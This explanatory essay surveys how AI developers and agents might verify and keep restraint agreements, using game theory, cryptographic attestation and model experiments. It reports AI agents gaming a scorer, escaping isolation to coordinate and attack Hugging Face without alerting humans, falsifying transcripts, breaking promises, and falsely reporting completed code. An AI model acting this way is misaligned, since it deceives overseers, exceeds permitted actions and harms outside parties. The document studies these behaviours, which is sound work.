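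Both methods depend on cryptography, which AI may weaken. On 2 December 2026, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries" affecting the security of some cryptographic systems now in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the National Security Agency warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade*). If the affected systems include any that sign attestations, a forger could impersonate a trusted chip until engineers replaced those systems. Adversaries who had collected a company's encrypted messages to an inspector could also read its secrets years later.

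Proof of identity makes trust in a model last longer, because a partner that has come to trust the model can check that it is still dealing with the same one. People have no equivalent, since a passport doesn't show whether its holder's intentions have changed. Even for a model, though, proof of identity doesn't show what it will do.

### Conduct: what is going on in the data centre?

A developer can prove that it trained a model by producing the model, but to prove that it didn't train one, it has to account for everything its chips were doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must check that the computing a developer declares is described accurately and follows the rules. They must also check that the developer has declared all of its computing, which means accounting for the data centres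 they know about and making sure there are no others.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes compute accounting, a method for checking known data centres. The developer supplies verified records of every job, and inspectors add up the computation the jobs required. If the total matches the chips' capacity, none was left over for a forbidden training run. The sum has to be accurate, because a 5% error in a data centre with 100,000 chips leaves 5,000 chips unexplained, and Baker and colleagues count thousands of chips running for several months as large-scale use.

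A developer could also cheat within the records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the examples of splitting a large training run among small, innocent-looking data centres and disguising training as inference, the ordinary running of a finished model. As algorithms improve, a dangerous run needs fewer chips, so inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller sites.

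Hidden data centres are harder still. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data going into and out of a cluster without a processor that both sides trust, but it explicitly excludes undeclared clusters. Indirect evidence might help. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests matching every publicly available model to a verified training run. If they all match, a large secret run is less likely, although a developer could still pass the check by keeping its secret model for internal use.

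An AI system is badly placed to check by itself whether another is keeping to an agreement. It has only its inputs to go on, and whoever controls its hardware controls those inputs. An agent could sincerely assure a partner that no training was under way while its owner trained a successor in another building. A human inspector could ask to walk through that building, but an AI inspector would need sensors that its hosts had not tampered with. Greater intelligence would help it interpret the readings but would not remove the need for reliable sensors.

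Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle detect violations independently:

- security features built into AI chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies

They expect that states could get around the technical layers until research on them makes substantial progress. The layers that rely on people could start sooner, but they work partly because a large secret project needs many accomplices, any of whom might talk. As AI systems take over AI research, a secret project will need fewer people. AI workers could also report violations, but the developer they would be reporting is the one that trains them. Automation may therefore make verification that relies on people less effective than it is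 today.

AI agents can check each other more easily when both have access to the relevant facts. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, had one GPT-4.1 agent propose trades and another approve or reject them. The trader could attach specific claims, for example that the risk was within the limit, and the risk manager checked them in random audits. Let *V* be what the trader gains from getting a bad trade approved, *L* the penalty for being caught and *p* the chance of being caught. Leaving aside the cost of writing the claims, lying does not pay if

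*p* ≥ *V* / (*V* + *L*)

If an undetected lie gains 1 and a detected lie brings a penalty of 3, audits must catch a quarter of lies to remove the incentive to lie. If the gain rises to 100 and the penalty stays the same, they must catch 97%. Random audits therefore suit routine dealings much better than a race, where a lie can gain far more.

In the experiment, hardly any borderline but acceptable trades went through without claims, partly because the rules required the risk manager to reject borderline proposals that lacked them. When the trader attached claims, many more of these trades went through, and the risk manager approved few bad trades however often it audited. However, the simulation supplied the true figures for the audits, and rival AI developers would not have such figures.

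### When inspection reveals too much

Verification can harm an honest party, because inspectors may learn more than they need to. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that rational states may go to war because each has private information, such as its military strength, and a reason to misrepresent it. A strong state wants its rival to know its strength, but a weak state would also claim to be strong, so the rival believes neither.

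In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk examine a war of this kind. In a made-up example of how such a war comes about, countries A and B dispute a territory worth 1, and war would do 0.1 of damage to each. B has a 60% chance of winning if it is strong and a 20% chance if it is weak, but only B knows which it is. Fighting is therefore worth 0.5 to a strong B and 0.1 to a weak one, and B accepts any offer at least that good.

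If A offers 0.5, B always accepts and A keeps 0.5. If A offers 0.1, a weak B accepts and A keeps 0.9, but a strong B fights and A can expect only 0.3. The low offer is better for A if A thinks B is less than two-thirds likely to be strong. But if A makes that offer and B is strong, they go to war, although giving B 0.6 and A 0.4 would have been better for both than fighting.

B could invite A's inspectors to count its troops. Often, being able to disclose strength solves the problem, because the strong do so and everyone takes silence as weakness. But suppose B also has a weak point in one of two places. A would not risk a sneak attack without knowing which, but its inspectors would find out. B is then better off keeping them out, even though this means the war goes ahead.

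DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure conditional. Each player submits a device that reveals its owner's secrets and carries out an agreed plan only if the other player has also submitted the agreed device. The plan can include not attacking the weak point. If the other player submits anything else, the device reveals nothing and punishes that player. With these devices, as with Tennenholtz's programs, the players can reach any achievable outcome that gives each of them at least what it could expect under punishment, including the efficient ones, where no player can do better without another doing worse.

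The proof assumes that players cannot fake what they disclose and that the devices bind them. DiGiovanni and Clifton present the result as an upper limit on cooperation and say that current systems lack these abilities. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) adds that revealing a model's source code, which some versions of the method require, may be impractical.

AI developers are in much the same position as country B. A company that opened its data centres to inspection could show that it was keeping a pact, but might also expose its algorithms, its weights and the gaps in its security. One remedy would be an inspector that forgets what it has seen, which people can't do on purpose but Schlegel and Sun argue an AI system could. The AI would run inside an enclave that deleted what it had learned once it reached a decision, and attestation would prove to outsiders that the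 program worked this way.

In one example, a spy wants to sell the KGB a list of American agents. The KGB won't pay until it has checked the list, but once it has read the names it has no reason to pay. The sale becomes possible if the KGB can read the list and then verifiably forget it unless the deal goes through. Similarly, an AI inspector could study a developer's training records, report only whether they complied with the agreement, and forget everything else.

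Verifiable forgetting fails if somebody keeps a copy outside the enclave or if information leaks through a known weakness. Even when it works, the inspector can no longer explain how it reached an unfavourable verdict if the developer disputes it.

### Cooperation under partial transparency

Most agents will meet with partial knowledge of each other. An agent may know which company built its partner, or be able to question it without seeing its weights. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, study how much knowledge cooperation requires. Their prisoner's dilemma pays 2 for mutual cooperation and 3 for defecting alone, as before, but 0 for mutual defection and −1 for cooperating alone. Defecting still gains a player 1 point whatever the other does.

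Each player chooses one of eight programs, including DupocBot.

| Program | When it cooperates |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always |
| DefectBot | Never |
| TitForTatBot | If the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot |
| DBot | Unless the opponent cooperates with DefectBot |
| OBot | If the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | If the opponent defects against DefectBot and cooperates with CooperateBot or with a simulated EBot |
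| DupocBot | If it finds a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it |
| CupodBot | Unless it finds a proof that the opponent will defect against it |

With full transparency, each program knows exactly which program it faces. There are then three kinds of equilibrium. In the first, the players always cooperate and get 2 each. In the second, they always defect and get 0. In the third, each player chooses at random among CooperateBot, OBot and EBot, both cooperate 11 times out of 18, and each averages 1.5. Full cooperation depends on DupocBot, which each player chooses with a probability of at least one-ninth in every fully cooperative equilibrium.

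Duclaux and colleagues then used replicator dynamics, a standard model of competition in which programs that earn more than average become more common. Every population they simulated ended in full cooperation. DupocBot sometimes displaced all the other programs, but more often it survived alongside CooperateBot and TitForTatBot. Three other libraries of seven to twelve programs gave similar results, with full cooperation in at least 97.5% of runs.

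The researchers also showed that CupodBot, the friendlier program, cooperates with DupocBot and gets defection in return, as Critch, Dennis and Russell had expected. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout one program's code produces the other program. The same swap turns any proof of what one program does against the other into an equally long proof that the other does the opposite. The two programs must therefore take opposite actions when they meet, and since DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, DupocBot must be the one that defects.

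With partial transparency, a program receives a probability that its opponent is each of the eight programs, rather than seeing the opponent's code. It adds up the probabilities of the programs it would cooperate with and cooperates if the total reaches a set level of caution. Suppose DupocBot receives a 50% probability that it faces another DupocBot, 30% for TitForTatBot and 20% for DefectBot. It would cooperate with the first two, whose probabilities total 80%, so it cooperates if its caution is 0.8 but not if it is 0.9.

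Transparency is the share of uncertainty about the opponent that this information removes, from 0, where none is removed, to 1, where the opponent is identified exactly. The researchers blurred the information by making it hard to tell apart either programs that behave alike or programs with similar code. They then tested 101 levels of transparency at nine levels of caution.

Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency rose. When caution was 0.8 and the information was about behaviour, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium and every simulated population reached it. When caution was 0.5, the transparency threshold was 0.14 for information about behaviour and 0.07 for information about code. When caution was 1, cooperation required full transparency. Below the threshold, populations ended in mutual defection, except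 in a few narrow ranges where they cycled without settling.

This is encouraging for ordinary dealings, because agents that accept some risk can cooperate while knowing little about each other. In an AI race, however, a country that could lose everything by trusting a defector would presumably be very cautious and need something close to full transparency. The exact thresholds also depend on the choice of eight programs and on an assumption about an unsolved problem concerning the length of proofs. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still appeared at high transparency, but not at a single threshold.

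Knowing more about another AI helps only if the information shows how it will act. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can always switch to a program that looks the same to its opponent but acts differently, players who each settle on one program will both defect, as they would in the ordinary game. A rival might know a model's size, developer and writing style, and still know nothing about whether the model will keep a pact. Tests of behaviour have the same weakness, because an agent can act differently on any input that the tests don't cover. They restrain only agents that can't tell a test from a real situation, and Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it could tell.

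### Can detection keep up with deception?

The optimistic view depends on AI systems getting better at detecting each other's deception. But they will presumably also get better at deceiving each other, and detection may not improve faster.

Reading what models write is becoming less useful because they need to write less and can tamper with the record. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that METR found falsified passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated from the OpenAI incident of July 2026. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model did better when they could read descriptions of its internal activity. If developers trained a model against such a tool, the model might learn to keep its plans out of the descriptions.

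Some checks do not become easier to fool as the deceiver gets smarter. AI agents wrote most of the 159,000 lines of formal mathematics behind the results of Duclaux and colleagues. The researchers did not have to trust those agents, because the proof checker Lean verified every theorem. A cleverer agent could not have got a false theorem past a sound checker. Similarly, a power meter records a data centre's electricity use whatever the models inside intend, provided nobody has tampered with it. Identity and conduct may therefore stay verifiable between very capable systems if the cryptography and sensors remain secure. Verifying disposition is more of a contest between deceiver and verifier, at least until somebody can prove useful properties of large neural networks.

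Imperfect detection can be enough for restraint to work. In the stag-hunt version of the AI race, a country does better to hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 46% likely to do the same. Suppose its initial estimate is 30%, and an inspection clears 95% of rivals that will hold back but mistakenly clears 20% of those that won't. A clean result then raises its estimate to 67%, and it holds back. If better deception increases the share mistakenly cleared from 20% to 50%, a clean result raises the estimate to only 45%, and the country rushes.

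## Communication: whether more talk helps

When agents can't verify each other's intentions, they may have to rely on each other's word. AI systems can easily produce enormous quantities of cheap talk, meaning messages that take no effort to send and bind nobody. Whether it helps them hold back depends on the game they are in and on how they treat promises.

### What words can change

Suppose one player in the earlier stag hunt says she will cooperate. If the other believes her, his best reply is to cooperate too, and she then does best by keeping her word. She gains nothing by lying, because a defector gets 1 whatever the other player does. Her message is therefore believable, and it can move both players from the bad equilibrium to the good one.

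In a prisoner's dilemma where each player gains 2 points if the other cooperates, a player who plans to defect would still promise to cooperate, so the promise tells the other player nothing. Even a player who believed the promise would gain a point by defecting. Talk should therefore change nothing between self-interested players who meet only once.

An AI race can have the same credibility problem even when it is a stag hunt. When each country puts the risk from its own rush at 50%, the earlier illustrative values give a country that rushes 0.5 if its rival holds back and 0.35 if its rival rushes too. A country that plans to rush therefore has a reason to promise restraint, which gives its rival a reason to doubt the promise.

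People cooperate more after talking, even when theory predicts they won't. In a 1995 review of more than 100 experiments on social dilemmas, David Sally found that face-to-face discussion raised cooperation by roughly 40 percentage points, including in games played only once. One explanation is that people dislike breaking promises. Suppose a player in a prisoner's dilemma gets 3 points for defecting against a cooperator and 2 if both cooperate. If the guilt of breaking a promise to cooperate is as bad as losing 1.5 points, defecting against a cooperator is worth only 1.5, less than cooperating, and the game becomes a stag hunt. Talk can work this way for AI systems only if something similar deters them from breaking promises.

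### How AI systems talk

AI agents can write to each other faster than people can, at any hour, and repeat an argument without tiring. This persistence could win over an agent that is blocking a good agreement, but also wear down one that has good reasons to refuse. Agents that run on the same model share its training data, so they may understand very short messages that would puzzle an outsider.

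An agent can also share its whole context, meaning everything it has read and written during a task. This would be more informative than a promise, because it would include any private plan to break the promise. But the receiver would have to verify that the sender hadn't edited it. Two copies of a model could in principle also exchange the numbers inside their networks, though different models would need a way to translate them.

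### Short messages in simple games

Even short messages help models cooperate in simple games. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, a 2025 pilot study, let players in a four-player stag hunt exchange a single word. Cooperation in groups of four different models rose from 0% to 96.7%. In groups of two pairs, each pair from one model family, cooperation was already 52.2% without messages and rose to 100% with them.

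In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) tested four small models in four ten-round games, including the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. A one-sentence message before each move raised cooperation by 18 to 23 percentage points, depending on the game. The gain was about as large in a game where cooperating is best whatever the other player does, so players don't need to trust each other.

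Much of the benefit seems to have come from agents changing their moves less often. Without messages, 91.5% of the agents running on the Qwen model changed their move in every round. Across all the models and games, messages cut the switching rate from 63.8% to 18.9%. Larger models may need this help less, though discussion also reduced overuse among the more capable models in GovSim.

### Do models keep their promises?

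Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, gave nine models public promises, told them to maximise their own payoff, and let them choose their moves privately in six one-shot games. The models broke the promise in 56.6% of scenarios.

Many of these breaches did the group no harm. In one game, five fishers can each catch up to 5 fish, and the lake collapses if they take more than 15 in total. If all five have announced a catch of 2, one can take 5 without hurting anybody. Models took such harmless gains in 73% of the scenarios that offered one, compared with 38% for gains that harmed the group. In most cases the models did not acknowledge in their written reasoning that they were breaking a promise. But the experimenters had assigned the promises, so a model that ignored one had not necessarily set out to deceive.

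A companion study by the same group, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), let GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama-4-Maverick make their own promises. Groups of five agents played ten rounds of each game. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose its move.

No model was consistently honest or dishonest. Claude kept every promise in a game where the group's reward depends on the lowest effort anyone makes, and GPT-5.2 broke only 15% of its promises there. That game resembles a stag hunt, where the theory predicts fairly reliable announcements. But Claude broke 62% of its promises in a game where someone has to volunteer to make a sacrifice for the group.

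A restaurant game shows why broken promises are a poor measure of selfishness. Five diners split the bill equally. The cheap dish costs $2 and is worth $5 to the diner, while the expensive one costs $8 and is worth $10. Each diner gains $3 if everyone orders the cheap dish, but only $2 if everyone orders the expensive one. A lone diner who orders the expensive dish pays only a fifth of the $16 bill and gains $6.80, so the game is a five-player prisoner's dilemma.

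GPT-5.2 broke 97% of its promises in this game, and its groups settled on the expensive dish. Llama broke 98%, but its agents did so by announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one, which earned them almost the full $3. Claude broke every promise in the first round, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% in later rounds. It may have learned from the results, although Shi and colleagues caution that the change could also reflect sensitivity to the prompt.

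In the games where models broke their promises most often, more than 90% of the breaches already appeared in the model's private plan. A partner who could read that plan would have been warned, so letting agents read each other's whole contexts might help. But agents might write different plans if they knew others would read them.

When different models played together, some treated announcements as binding and others treated them as non-binding. As a result, some agents earned more than others from the first round, and the gap lasted all ten rounds. Agents from two companies could therefore agree to the same statement but differ on whether it was binding.

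An agent may also sincerely make a promise it can't keep. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines promises that rely on abilities the agent lacks, as when an assistant with no memory between conversations promises to remember something. An agent's promise that its company will not train a successor would also rely on an ability the agent lacks, since the company makes that decision.

### Two programmers who can't see each other's work

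Even agents with a common goal can talk a great deal and still fail to coordinate. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) introduced 652 programming tasks for pairs of agents. Each agent works on its own copy of the same software and adds a different feature. The features are compatible, but they often require changes to the same lines. The agents can message each other at any time. A pair succeeds if its changes merge and the merged code passes the tests for both features.

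Pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25% of the time, about half as often as a single agent that had to build both features. Two Qwen models showed smaller gaps, but they also did worse alone. In a smaller test on 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

Messages took up to a fifth of the agents' steps but made no significant difference to success. They did reduce conflicts between edits, especially when agents planned early. Pairs that sent a plan in the first turn had conflicts in 29.4% of runs, compared with 51.5% for the rest. But agents can agree on who edits which lines and still produce incompatible designs. In one case, they divided the lines successfully but never discussed which values their code should use.

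Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find the causes:

| Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| An agent ignored what its partner had said it was doing | 42% |
| An agent did not do what it had promised | 32% |
| Agents left out information or did not answer questions | 26% |

One agent promised to add a check at a particular place in the code and later reported that it had done so, but the check was missing. Its partner couldn't see this before the merge. The researchers suggest that training contributes to the problem because it teaches models to distrust claims they can't verify, while partners in separate workspaces have to rely on such claims. The most successful pairs made specific agreements, for example by naming the exact lines each agent would edit.

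These agents had no reason to cheat each other, so their broken promises look more like incompetence than defection. A restraint agreement could also fail through incompetence. But the models date from 2025, and newer agents have coordinated in far larger numbers.

### A message board with 1,200 agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. It meant to keep them isolated, but some found a way to leave each other messages. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These figures come from the evaluator METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two of its staff carried out with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

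Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They wanted to trick the automated scorer into passing them anyway, and hoped to find clues on Hugging Face about how the scorer worked. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. They often understood each other from a few words, perhaps because most of them ran on the same model. One agent that was running low on computing budget passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task, and the newcomer later coordinated hundreds of other agents.

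The agents developed rules as they went. They assigned owners to shared resources, asked each other to hold off on changing them, and let others veto risky steps. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, and at least 19 published keys. The rules often worked, but agents sometimes ignored requests to hold off, and one announced a risky step and allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto.

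METR concludes that the group reached milestones a single agent of similar ability probably could not have. But the group never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period under study, and some of the coordination may have been a distraction.

### Why some gave up their own runs

Some experiments could help the group but risked ruining the task of the agent that ran them. Coordinators looked for volunteers, often among agents with little budget left, and pressured those that hesitated. One agent tried to delay for two hours, then reasoned that "continuity and fairness says go". METR could not confirm that it ran the experiment, but other volunteers did end their own runs.

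In their reasoning, the agents often mentioned helping their "peers" or the "collective", and METR noticed no attempts to free-ride. If agents valued each other's success, they would need less enforcement than self-interested players do.

But many volunteers thought they had little to lose, so some of their sacrifices may have been small. They had already seen an answer they were not supposed to have, and believed the scorer would disqualify them for it. One volunteer decided that its prospects might be "near zero" even though it had a very large budget left. Another agent, which had first proposed a kind of experiment, cancelled its own attempt because it judged the risk to its task too high.

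Another possible explanation is that the agents treated the requests and assignments they received as instructions to obey. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases, and one volunteer reasoned that it should "obey collective". An agent that obeys whoever sends it assignments would be as useful to a group breaking restraint as to one organising it.

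The investigation can't establish which explanation is right. METR could not run experiments on the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents, and how the behaviour arose in training was outside its remit. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out what drove its choice. When the agents are copies of one model, their choices may have more to do with their similarity than with anything they said.

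### How rare was dissent?

Open refusal was rare. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack took off, more than 90% quickly joined it. METR describes one agent that refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another kept using stolen access but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. These are examples, not a full count, so the exact refusal rate is unknown.

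Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One of them still reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Talking with other agents can weaken an agent's restraint by making a violation seem normal.

In the clearest case of one agent restraining another, an agent planned to email a researcher for access to a private dataset and asked the board for consent or a veto. A second agent vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first complied. The second agent's own discoveries had made the attack possible, so it was objecting to this method and not to the whole effort.

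METR reports no case in which an agent persuaded others to stop the attack itself. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. According to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), OpenAI apparently did not learn that its agents had attacked an outside company until Hugging Face disclosed the incident.

These findings have several limits. The investigators had six days on site to study about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI decided which dates and questions the investigation covered, and it could redact the report. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the material, although that model had powered about 5% of the agents. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, so it may have made the agents look better than they were. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face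 incident and the road ahead* also says the agents were "operating under reduced safeguards", so models in ordinary use might refuse more often.

### From joint action to joint restraint

Some of the agents' rules were small cases of collective restraint. In one team, only the owner of a shared file was supposed to change it. When the file disappeared and the owner did not respond, a teammate with a backup hesitated to break the rule. It announced a countdown for objections and restored the file only when none came. In another case, an agent never returned from a risky experiment. Others warned against repeating it, and the group became much more cautious.

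In both cases, restraint served a goal the agents shared. They were far less successful at restraining each other when the harm fell on outsiders. The sacrifices also helped other agents cheat, against the wishes of the company running them, so the agents were colluding as well as being generous.

Joint restraint also requires more agents to cooperate than joint action does. The attack could have gone ahead even if hundreds of agents had refused, because a few breakthroughs were enough and agents shared them freely. But if any one of 700 agents can cause the harm alone, all 700 must hold back, as in the unilateralist's curse. If each independently has a 99.9% chance of holding back, the chance that all of them will is only about 50%. Identical agents would not choose independently, but the same asymmetry applies to persuasion. An agent recruiting for the attack needed to persuade only some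 of the others, while an agent trying to prevent it would have had to persuade almost all of them.

Most of the agents on the board also wanted the same thing, and one agent's success took nothing from another. Rival developers' agents would lack that advantage. If the developers are racing, their agents gain from misleading each other, and a message board gives them no reason to believe what they read.

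## Copies, near-copies and merged agents

Two agents that run on the same model may be able to coordinate without communicating, because each can predict the other from its own reasoning. People can rarely do this, since no two think exactly alike. But thinking alike guarantees only that two agents will make the same choice, which could be to defect.

### A dilemma against an exact copy

Suppose an AI plays a single prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, and both receive the same prompt. The same reasoning will lead both to the same choice, so the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation, worth 2 points to each, and mutual defection, worth 1.

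Evidential decision theory recommends the action that has the best expected payoff, assuming you take it. It recommends that the AI cooperate, because if the AI cooperates, so does its copy. Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects. It recommends that the AI defect, because the AI's choice has no effect on the copy's and defecting gains a point whatever the copy does. Two copies that follow causal decision theory therefore get 1 point each, while two that follow evidential decision theory get 2 each.

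The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called a similar argument for cooperating "superrationality". A superrational player assumes that equally rational players facing the same problem will reach the same answer, so they pick the answer that is best if everyone picks it.

The evidential argument also works for partners that are merely similar. If the other player makes the same choice as you with probability *p*, the expected payoffs are:

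- for cooperating, *p* × 2 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = 2*p*
- for defecting, *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 3 = 3 − 2*p*

Cooperating is better when *p* is above 3/4. At 80% it is worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4, and at 70% these figures are reversed.

A causal decision theorist rejects this calculation because it makes the partner's chance of cooperating depend on your choice, at *p* if you cooperate but only 1 − *p* if you defect. On this view, the partner has some fixed chance *q* of cooperating, which you don't know and can't change. Cooperating is then worth 2*q* and defecting is worth 3*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*q*, which is always one point more.

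Causal theorists support their view with a puzzle called the smoking lesion. In it, smoking is harmless, but a lesion some people are born with causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes. Smoking would then be a sign that you're more likely to get cancer, but quitting wouldn't lower your risk. Cooperating in order to have a cooperative partner seems to make the same mistake as quitting smoking to avoid the cancer.

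Defenders of cooperation reply that a copy's choice is more than evidence of what the other copy will do, because the same computation produces both choices. Even an agent that follows causal decision theory would accept part of this if asked before being copied. It would want to bind both copies to cooperate, because that decision would affect them both.

### Near-copies

Exact copies are rare in practice. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) points out that two LLM agents would need the same underlying model at the same numerical precision, the same surrounding software and the same prompt. Even these agents can choose differently, because language models usually pick their words partly at random. If each cooperates 60% of the time, they will make different choices about half the time. Their best shared policy is still to always cooperate, because if both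 cooperate with probability *q*, each can expect 1 + *q* points.

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that know only how similar they are to each other. Two principals each submit an agent to play a prisoner's dilemma. Before choosing, each agent sees a noisy measure of how much the two agents differ. In the simplest version, each principal chooses only a threshold, and its agent cooperates if the measured difference is no higher than that threshold. The measured difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1.

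If both principals choose a threshold of 1, the number never exceeds it and both agents always cooperate. Suppose one principal tries to cheat by lowering its threshold to 0.9. Its own agent now defects in 20% of games, but the gap of 0.1 also makes the other agent defect in 10%. With the usual payoffs, the cheater gains 1 point each time its own agent defects and loses 2 each time the other agent does. On average it gains 0.2 points per game and loses 0.2, so it gains nothing overall. If a partner's cooperation were worth more than 2 points, the cheater would lose overall.

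This argument doesn't depend on evidential decision theory, because the principals choose thresholds and lowering one causes the other side to defect more often. It also requires much less openness than letting programs read each other's code, as programs that cooperate with exact copies do. Under certain conditions, the best equilibria give evenly matched players equal payoffs, so they would not have to bargain over the unequal deals that open code allows.

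Neural networks reached this kind of cooperation only after pretraining. When the researchers trained randomly initialised networks against each other, all 26 runs ended in mutual defection or close to it. After they pretrained networks to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random opponents, 26 of 28 runs ended in partial cooperation. The average payoff was −2.77, where mutual defection gives −5 and full cooperation gives −1.

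### What models do with a similarity score

Kundu and colleagues ran a comparable test on nine language models. They told each model to maximise its own points in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Some prompts also gave a percentage for how similar its partner's decision-making was to its own. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time.

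Six of the nine models never cooperated at 0% similarity to their partner and always cooperated at 100%, switching between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level because it tended to treat its partner as a separate decision-maker, as causal decision theory does. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but its cooperation fell to zero as similarity rose further. In one run at 80%, it calculated an expected payoff of 1.6 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting, so it cooperated. In a run at 100%, it reasoned that defecting was the dominant choice, that its partner would see this too, and that both would therefore defect.

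Several models calculated that cooperation becomes worthwhile at 50% similarity, not 75%, because they took the percentage as the chance that the partner copies their choice. They assumed that a partner who doesn't copy chooses independently. If such a partner defects, cooperating at similarity *s* is worth 2*s* and defecting is worth 1. The two thresholds are consistent, since a partner who copies a model's choice half the time and otherwise tosses a coin will match it 75% of the time.

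The models' written reasoning nearly always mentioned their own payoff and rarely the total for both players. So this kind of cooperation could work between agents that don't care about each other, which would be useful to rival developers.

But the models relied too readily on the similarity score. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude responded to similarity in random die rolls or coin tosses much as they did to similarity in moral judgements. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly ignored the random scores, but still cooperated in about 25% and 67% of cases, respectively, when the score reached 100%. People have a related weakness, and are more helpful to strangers who share their birthday. An agent could forge a high score to exploit others.

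The results also depended heavily on which test the researchers used to produce a genuine score. The models achieved about 72% of the possible gain from cooperation when the score reflected how often two models gave the same answers to moral or personality questions. The gain nearly disappeared when the score came from a very hard exam, on which the models' answers often differed. Neither kind of test directly measures whether a partner will keep an agreement.

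### Told that they face themselves

A model might also cooperate with a copy out of something like loyalty. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) tested how models play a 20-round public goods game when told that their partner is either "another AI agent" or the model itself. The two players each received 10 points a round, and the game multiplied their contributions by 1.6 and split the total equally. In fact, GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3.

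When both players had instructions to prioritise collective welfare, all four models gave 0.4 to 2.8 points less per round when told they were playing against themselves. When both had instructions to maximise their own payoff, all four gave 2.0 to 3.3 points more. Most of these differences shrank to less than a point, and some reversed, when the researchers reworded the prompt and stopped repeating the partner's name each round.

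Games between four real copies gave mixed results too. Claude Sonnet 4 with collective instructions gave up to about 2.5 points more when its partners were identified as copies, while Llama 4 with selfish instructions gave less. One possible explanation, which seems more likely than loyalty, is that a model takes the name as a hint about how its partner will play and interprets that hint in light of its own instructions.

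Another study supports this explanation. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Cuhel, Za and Panos analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models. When the other agent's choices matched theirs, the models cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy.

Outside an experiment, an agent would first have to find out whether its partner was a copy. It probably couldn't tell from the partner's writing. *Know Thyself?* (2025) found that ten leading models generally failed to recognise their own text, although *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) notes that other studies found some ability to do so. Cryptographic proof of which model is running would be more reliable, though it would not reveal the partner's instructions.

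### Which decision theory do models follow?

The dilemma against a copy closely resembles Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. You can take a closed box alone or take it along with an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that you would leave the open one. Under causal decision theory, you should take both boxes, because your choice can't change what is already in the closed one. Under evidential decision theory, you should take only the closed box, because people who do so usually get the $1 million.

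*Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder* reports that, in tests, the leading models of early 2026 took only the closed box in Newcomb's problem but chose to smoke in the smoking lesion problem. Evidential decision theory supports only the first choice and causal decision theory only the second. Functional decision theory supports both, because it treats a choice as the output of a computation that a copy or predictor may also run but a lesion does not. But both puzzles are well known, so the models may have repeated popular answers.

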